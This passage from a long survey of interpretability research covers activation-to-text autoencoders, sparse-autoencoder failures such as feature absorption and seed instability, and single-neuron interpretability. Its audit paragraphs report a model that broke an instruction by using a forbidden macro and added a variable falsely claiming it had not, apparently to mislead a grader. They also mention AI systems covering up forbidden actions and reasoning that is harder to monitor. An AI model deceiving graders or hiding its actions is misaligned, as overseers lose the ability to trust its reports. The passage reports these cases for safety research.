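Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true, because the two modules could in principle learn a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

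During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped explain why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

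In a second case, the auditors rigged a software tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of feature connections supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team took this as a sign that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

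In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the method revealed reasoning that the model hadn't written down. The model had used a macro despite an instruction not to, and had added a variable stating that it had used none. According to the descriptions, this variable was meant to mislead a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the method to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Even without access to the training data behind the misalignment, these agents found its cause more effectively than agents with other tools.

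The reconstructor can also turn an edited description into a steering vector:

steering vector = reconstruction(edited text) − reconstruction(original text)

This method resembles the difference of means, but it uses one pair of descriptions instead of two sets of examples. In one test, Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse and steered with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time, and the researchers don't present the method as a better way to steer.

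The method's main weakness is confabulation. Its descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that wasn't in the passage. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are also more reliable. But the team could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was thinking. A natural language autoencoder spares researchers the work of labelling features, but they have to confirm its descriptions by other means.

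### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year after DeepMind did. Its main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

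One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less complete record of its thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what led to those decisions. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

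## Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own building blocks?

Anyone who tries to understand a model by breaking it into parts assumes that the model has definite parts and that the method finds them. If both are true, an auditor with a complete list of an SAE's features might be able to check a claim such as "this model will never lie". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). SAE dictionaries meet none of these conditions, but that doesn't make every feature in them an artefact of the method.

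### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. In their small model, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Splitting a feature lowers the reconstruction error without increasing the number of features active at once. Suppose the activations are (1, 0.2) on algebra and (1, −0.2) on geometry. A single mathematics feature along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.04 on each topic. Separate features for algebra and geometry leave no error, and only one is active at a time.

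*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split in a Gemma Scope dictionary, with one feature for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a small l. The paper doesn't treat this as a serious problem, since both features are easy to recognise and either level of detail may suit a given purpose. But splitting makes feature counts unreliable, because the number of features found for a topic depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

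Feature absorption does more harm, because it leaves gaps that the label doesn't reveal. It arises when one concept always comes with another, as the word "short" always comes with starting with S. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it by training an SAE with four units on four artificial features in perpendicular directions. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the unit for feature 0 stayed inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the unit for feature 1 pointed in the direction of the two features added together. Using one active unit instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, which is also why the earlier feature for female words didn't activate on "Lily".

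The same thing happened in a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Its "starts with S" feature scored 0.81 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision (how often the label fits when the feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the label fits). But it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. That feature's direction overlapped with the direction a probe had learned for "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did. But the feature was about five times as strong, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activations.

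Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before ablating it. The model therefore did represent the first letter of "short" in the usual direction, but the SAE captured it as part of the "short" feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't get rid of it. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that the general feature often stays weakly active while more specific ones make up the difference. For safety monitoring, which cases a feature misses matters as much as how many. A general deception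 feature could miss exactly the kinds of deception that were common enough in the SAE's training text to get their own features.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired features across the two SAEs to maximise overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 42 per cent of features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

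Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine random seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical Pythia SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were interpretable. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. The closest feature in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign-language text, so someone who trained only that second SAE would have had no sign that the first feature could exist.

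The loss has many local minima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights can improve, and the seed influences which one training reaches. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature direction reappeared across runs. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

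Removing the stable features also had a much larger effect on both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing the unstable ones, even though the team removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable features, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

As a group, however, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise. Each run divided that region up differently. The team reproduced this with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Any two directions that aren't parallel are enough to describe a plane, so two runs can describe the same plane with different directions. The 80 ordinary features reappeared almost every time, whereas those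 in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that this mechanism can cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

If a feature reappears across training runs, that is good evidence that it reflects something in the activations, but it doesn't rule out a fault that all runs share. The training objective favors merging "short" with "starts with S" in every run, so an absorbed feature could reappear each time.

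### Larger dictionaries do not settle on one set

Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain all the true features, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature supplied information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

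Small dictionaries are incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size, and such features mostly reduced the error. One of them was a feature for the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger dictionary's error.

Large dictionaries have a different fault in that many of their features combine simpler ones. The team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary instead of on activations. It described each direction using about four of its 2,304 units. For example, it split the direction for Albert Einstein into units for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature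 from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-SAE's units also resembled features from a small SAE trained on activations.

Making a sparse autoencoder larger adds features that smaller ones missed, but it also creates features that are composites of others. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a canonical dictionary.

The evidence that dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that their features are composites. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the feature directions, so its components leave out much of what distinguishes those features. A model could also use the Einstein direction as a single unit even though it overlaps with the directions for science and Germany. The study covered two fairly small models, and the team remains unsure whether canonical units exist.

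### What the reconstruction leaves out

In the same GPT-2 dictionaries, the reconstruction error shrinks slowly. The last column of the table gives the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activations. On this scale, 0 is the model's performance when the activations are replaced with their average, and 1 is its performance when they are left unchanged.

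| Features | Squared error | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 0.876 |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 0.915 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 0.958 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 0.967 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 0.970 |

The first doubling cut the error by 18 per cent and the last by 6 per cent. Part of the error comes from missing features, such as "make sure", and part from the quick encoder, which got feature strengths wrong in the clock-face example. Some may also come from structure that no short sum of directions can describe. Adding the error back during steering does not explain that part of the activations.

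A small error wouldn't prove that the features are right either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE was given the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

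These activations were simpler than real ones because the features occurred independently. The experiment still shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee correct features, even when the activations are built to fit the superposition hypothesis.

### Days of the week on a circle

An SAE assigns each feature a single direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation separates it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. The paper found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months.

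Seven days evenly spaced around a circle are 360 / 7 = 51.4 degrees apart, so two coordinates, (cos 51.4n°, sin 51.4n°), describe day number n. However, an SAE can't give features negative strengths, and its penalty discourages activating two features where one would do, so it tends to learn many features around the circle. With one feature for each day, neighbouring directions would have a dot product of cos 51.4°, or 0.62, and the dictionary would contain seven features but no record of their order. Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping SAE features with similar directions.

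To test whether models use the circle, the researchers asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activations at the day's token to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing all the activations at that token. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

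Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moved the activations slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, using prompts in which Llama-3.1-8B had to predict an hour. Moving the activations up to halfway towards the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

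That result is weaker evidence against SAEs, because seven features reasonably describe seven states, even if they omit the order. Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Feucht and others, who found that a model can place cyclic concepts on a circle without using the circle for the calculation. It is unknown how many concepts need several dimensions, and Engels and colleagues were unsure why they had found so few clear cases. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can capture such concepts either with a compact group of features that together span the whole shape or with many features that each cover a small region. In both cases, the features represent the concept as a group, not individually.

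### Random networks and a dead salmon

If SAE features reflect what a model has learned, features from a model that has learned nothing should score much worse on tests of interpretability. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model label the features and test the labels. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained network.

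A further control suggests why. The researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a word was never represented the same way twice, and the label scores fell almost to chance. A random network, by contrast, still represents a word consistently each time it occurs. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "contact" in the random network's activations, and a labelling model can describe that feature correctly, even though the network has learned nothing.

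This refutes the argument that high average label scores prove an SAE has found learned concepts. As Heap and colleagues say, it doesn't show that features of trained models are meaningless. In their data, features of the trained models responded to a growing variety of words in later layers, while features of the random models stayed tied to one or a few. The label scores missed this difference. Seed stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply.

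Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. In one version, each feature direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. This restriction still leaves room for learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it has learned. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With fixed random directions, the share of variance that a JumpReLU SAE explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, so training the directions matters.

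*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses such results to argue for statistical controls in general. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 false positives.

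Searching a dictionary of a million features for one that separates honest texts from deceptive ones carries the same danger. If a useless feature has a one in a thousand chance of appearing to separate them, the search will turn up about a thousand such features. Correcting for the number of tests solves this part of the problem, but it wouldn't have exposed the features in Heap's random networks, because those features did track words. The paper therefore recommends repeating the analysis on a comparison network, such as one with random weights, one with a single block reset, or a partly trained version. A finding counts for more if it is clearly stronger in the real model.

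Controls of this kind can't show which explanation is right when several fit the data. The paper calls this non-identifiability and describes it as the deeper problem. For example, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs from different seeds, and each SAE gives a workable description of the same activations.

### How far do the defenders' replies succeed?

Many researchers who use SAEs accept that the features aren't unique but say they don't need to be. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise choosing its size to suit the task. This approach works well for discovery. OpenAI's toxic persona feature helped explain misaligned models, whether or not another seed would have produced it. But the approach doesn't justify claims that a model lacks a feature or that a dictionary is complete. An auditor who finds no feature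 for deception may have the wrong seed or too small a dictionary. Researchers who take this approach also have to show that SAEs are useful for a given task, and simpler methods often did better when the concept was known in advance.

Newer training methods reduce some of these faults, but no design has yet fixed them all. Matryoshka SAEs suffer less from absorption, and Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from many runs and keeping those that reappeared most often, with almost no loss in reconstruction. But reducing one fault can make another worse. An older ReLU SAE had almost no unstable features (0.3 per cent) but explained 83 per cent of the variance, while a TopK SAE explained 89 per cent with about 10 per cent unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues didn't measure absorption in this comparison. With longer training, the unstable share levelled off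 at about 8 per cent. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the designs that recovered less than a tenth of the mix of rarer and more common features in the artificial data.

The most persuasive reply is that intervening on features provides evidence that observing their activations can't. Suppressing the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model repair a broken program. A random network can contain a feature that tracks a word, but suppressing that feature won't have such an effect. The experiment shows that changing activations along the feature's direction affects the model's output, but not that the direction is one of the model's own units. If the model uses a different direction that has a cosine of 0.6 with the SAE's, adding 10 units along the SAE's direction also adds 6 units along the model's, which may be enough to change the output.

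Korznikov and colleagues found this weakness in a standard editing test. The test copies selected feature strengths from one city's name to another's, to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. Fully trained SAEs scored about 0.72 and the partly random ones 0.73. Even SAEs with completely random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. This is probably because the test learns which of about 74,000 features to copy, and a large enough random collection can approximate many changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that networks often contain several routes that can each produce the same behaviour, so different interventions can support incompatible explanations.

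An intervention is therefore most informative when researchers compare it with a control that could plausibly have worked, such as the remainder of each concept vector in the J-lens experiments. An SAE feature that passed such a comparison, reappeared across seeds and had no equivalent in a random network would be a good candidate for one of the model's own building blocks.

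## Were single neurons interpretable all along?

A model's neurons don't have the main faults that researchers found in SAE features. They are the same for everyone who studies the model, and together they account for everything an MLP layer does, with no reconstruction error. Researchers moved away from neurons because most seemed uninterpretable.

The evidence against interpretable single neurons looked overwhelming in 2023 and 2024. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. According to the blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half the variance in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis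 about it. When Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of Claude 3 Sonnet's SAE features with the model's neurons, they found no closely matching neuron for 82 per cent of them.

These results do not all count equally against neurons. OpenAI's threshold was strict, and many SAE labels would also miss it. Van der Ben and colleagues reported average simulation scores of 0.57 to 0.71 for SAE features, which correspond to roughly a third to a half of the variance. The 82 per cent figure shows that neurons and SAE features divide up the model's activity differently, but both could still be interpretable. The median score of 0 is the most direct evidence, but it comes from a model with 512 neurons.

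### What a modern neuron computes

The simplest kind of neuron computes one weighted sum and passes it through a ReLU, so its activation is never negative. Most current language models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums and multiply them. In the notation of Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, slightly simplified, a neuron has gate weights g, input weights u and output weights w:

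activation = σ(g · x) × (u · x)

vector added to the residual stream = activation × w

In the common SwiGLU design, σ is the SiLU function, z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The table gives examples with invented readings.

| Gate reading, g · x | Input reading, u · x | SiLU of the gate | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
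| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

The gate mostly determines whether the neuron has much effect, and when the gate is open, the input reading along u determines the activation's sign. A strong positive activation adds a multiple of w to the stream, and a strong negative one adds a multiple of −w, which promotes the words that w suppresses. Because the two signs require opposite readings along u, they tend to occur on different texts. Cammarata calls them the neuron's two poles and counts their jobs separately. A researcher who pools the strongest activations of both signs will see two themes and may call the neuron polysemantic. One who collects only positive activations may be studying the pole that rarely fires.

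This can't explain OpenAI's result, because GPT-2's neurons have no gate. A separate problem with both designs is that researchers usually described neurons by the texts that activate them.

### Reading a neuron by what it writes

Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the residual stream both on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by those inputs, it would look like a typical polysemantic neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, point out that an existing automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. The sign of the activation also matters. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w, and anyone who looked up the words promoted by w would get its effect backwards.

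At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, which lists the words an activation tends to make the model say. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled.

Because of the words "at once", a neuron that writes "John" for both hackers and evangelists counts as adding one concept, however unrelated its inputs are. This way of counting is reasonable for predicting the neuron's effects, since later layers receive the vector and not the text that triggered it. It is less helpful for using the neuron to detect password cracking. The count also depends on the lens, which shows only single-token words, so it could miss a second concept that no single word expresses.

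In the same post, Shone and Dunlap answer two other objections to interpreting single neurons. The first is that representations seem to change from layer to layer, so a direction might mean one thing in layer 10 and another in layer 20. They tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

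### How many neurons does a behaviour need?

Readable neurons would be of limited use if every behaviour depended on hundreds of thousands of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper from the research group Transluce, tested this on grammar. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The parents" or "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons that reproduces the model's choice when every neuron outside the set is held at its average activation. They measured its faithfulness as

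faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

where each term is the model's preference for the correct verb form, and the baseline is the preference with all the neurons held at their averages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, the baseline by 0 and the circuit alone by 3.8. The faithfulness is then 0.95.

About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. When those 200 were held at their averages instead, almost all of the preference disappeared. SAE features trained on the same layers did no better.

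Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they tested them against the numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, rather than against the layer's neurons. Each of these numbers is a sum over all the neurons. A neuron with output weights (0.6, 0.8) changes two numbers whenever it fires, and a neuron in a real model changes thousands, so even a very simple calculation looks spread out. Using the neurons' activations before they are summed made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs with a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution. It treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers while tracing the effect backwards.

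They also studied questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the separate steps, such as mapping the city to the state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. Researchers had previously traced this kind of reasoning with cross-layer transcoders, which take a lot of compute to train.

Predicting ordinary text draws on far more of what a model has learned than a grammar task, which isolates one small difference. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested ordinary prediction in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. For every token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's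 chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent.

Templeton and colleagues had argued that the strongest SAE activations matter most, but the dispute about weak activations lacked a direct test of this kind. For these neurons, weak activations had little effect on the average prediction. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a neuron's influence to the top and bottom 3 per cent of its range.

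But that result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in every family without mixture-of-experts layers, though not equally steeply.

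| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons across 62 layers average about 4,600 per layer. Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries for the same family aim for 10 to 150 active features. The comparison isn't exact, because SAE reconstructions raise the loss by different amounts, but it shows that SAEs, despite their faults, give a far shorter list to read.

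The study also found that Goodfire's 7.8 per cent excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert's neurons counted, Goodfire's rule kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12 per cent were enough to stay within the same loss.

Experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons process only the tokens the router sends them, and the router may already have sorted those tokens by type. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router. It is unknown whether this applies to Goodfire's model, since its router depends much less on which token it receives.

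Average loss can miss serious damage to a model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes this point in general terms, not in reply to Goodfire. Destroying 95 per cent of the circuits in GPT-4 might barely change its predictions, because the remaining 5 per cent could handle most of the common cases. A neuron that matters once in a million tokens contributes almost nothing to the average, but a rare and dangerous behaviour might depend on such a neuron.

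### How many jobs does a neuron have?

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

The essay attributes the offshoots to a process it calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to respond to something close to what it already detects, then to something close to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would find two seemingly unrelated triggers. On the superposition account, triggers share a neuron because they rarely occur at the same time, so no such series of steps should link them.

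Cammarata has also re-examined the neuron for cats and cars that became the standard example of polysemanticity, and now says that it responds to a V shape common to both. Cammarata, Olah and their colleagues considered and rejected a similar kind of explanation in 2020.

Retraining InceptionV1, the network containing that neuron, gave better evidence than any reinterpreted example. If neurons in its last layer were hard to interpret because the network had too few neurons, a network of the same size trained on the same images should have had the same problem. Cammarata changed only the architecture, using later improvements that help deep layers learn, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99 or 100 per cent. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The small ones had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds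 of car, while the large ones had neurons for particular cars. "Easily interpretable" is a judgement, and InceptionV1 only classifies images, but the experiment undercuts the example from which much of the field had generalised.

The figure of 90 per cent is much less certain, as the essay acknowledges. It depends partly on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, and auditors could disagree about whether these are offshoots or separate jobs. The figure also depends on the tools. Some of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the software missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Among strong activations in small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent were not arbitrary mixtures.

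Re-examining failures until they make sense risks finding connections that aren't there, because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two ideas and people see themes easily. Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Watching a neuron acquire its triggers during training is a partial safeguard, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order. A better safeguard would be a blind test in which judges rate the functions of real neurons alongside random combinations of functions taken from different neurons.

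Outside reactions to the essay were mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review report, quotes three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

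The companion paper, published three weeks after these replies, relies less on the auditor's judgment of what belongs together. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each strong firing and which later neurons used it. They then grouped firings with similar connections into modes, so a mode is a role in the model's calculation rather than a topic. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed the others'. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for "Tornado". The clustering also depends on thresholds, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

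Avrahamy and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that most neurons mix several concepts, and try to separate these using only the neuron's weights. Their method rotates a neuron's weight vector slightly until it promotes a few words much more strongly than the rest, and records the result as a "vocabulary channel". It then blocks those words and starts again, 50 times for each vector. To check a channel, they had a language model write texts that matched its description. The channel passed if these texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly than neutral texts did. In two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71 and 58 per cent of channels passed, and in Gemma-2-2B, 46 and 47 per cent. SAE features used to split up the same neurons passed between 33 and 49 per cent of the time, and random directions at most 25 per cent.

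Removing one channel could also switch off one of a neuron's functions and leave the others working, which suggests that the parts are real. This needn't contradict Goodfire's results. A neuron for "diy" and "do it yourself" has one function with an offshoot by Cammarata's count, but could have several channels by Avrahamy's. Much of the disagreement is over how finely to divide a concept, and a percentage of "clean" neurons means little without a standard for doing so.

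### Can a description predict when a neuron fires?

Testing whether a description predicts when a neuron will fire avoids part of this problem, because a description can cover any number of functions and still predict correctly. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on each neuron and write a description, which they then gave to a judge model. The judge distinguished passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

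Random text makes the test easy because most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado. A description as vague as "places in America" would separate them from the Colorado neuron's examples nearly as well as an exact description would. Passages about Utah, or about musicians born in Denver, would be a harder test. In 2024, Goodfire used this kind of test for SAE features by making the judge choose among the features with the most similar labels.

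Even with 95 per cent accuracy, the judge could also be wrong about most of the passages it flags in ordinary text. Suppose that a neuron fires strongly in 1 passage in 100, and that the judge is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of passage. In 10,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires strongly and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16 per cent of its positive predictions would be right.

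The paper's other two tests are more demanding. In one, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that the judge had estimated token by token from the description. For strong firings, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair, which requires a description to be right about both when the neuron fires and how strongly. In the other test, a model used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague description would be unlikely to produce such texts, but the result is little evidence that the descriptions are right about weaker firings.

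None of these figures measures how accurate the descriptions would be on unusual inputs. In a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters suggested that an explanation of a model's behaviour should tell us more than we could learn by just reading the prompt. For the word "Colorado" in a travel guide, a neuron's description adds very little to the prompt. The proposed test cases include glitch tokens (rare strings that make models behave strangely) and the system prompts and written principles that developers give special weight in training.

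### Using neurons to steer and detect

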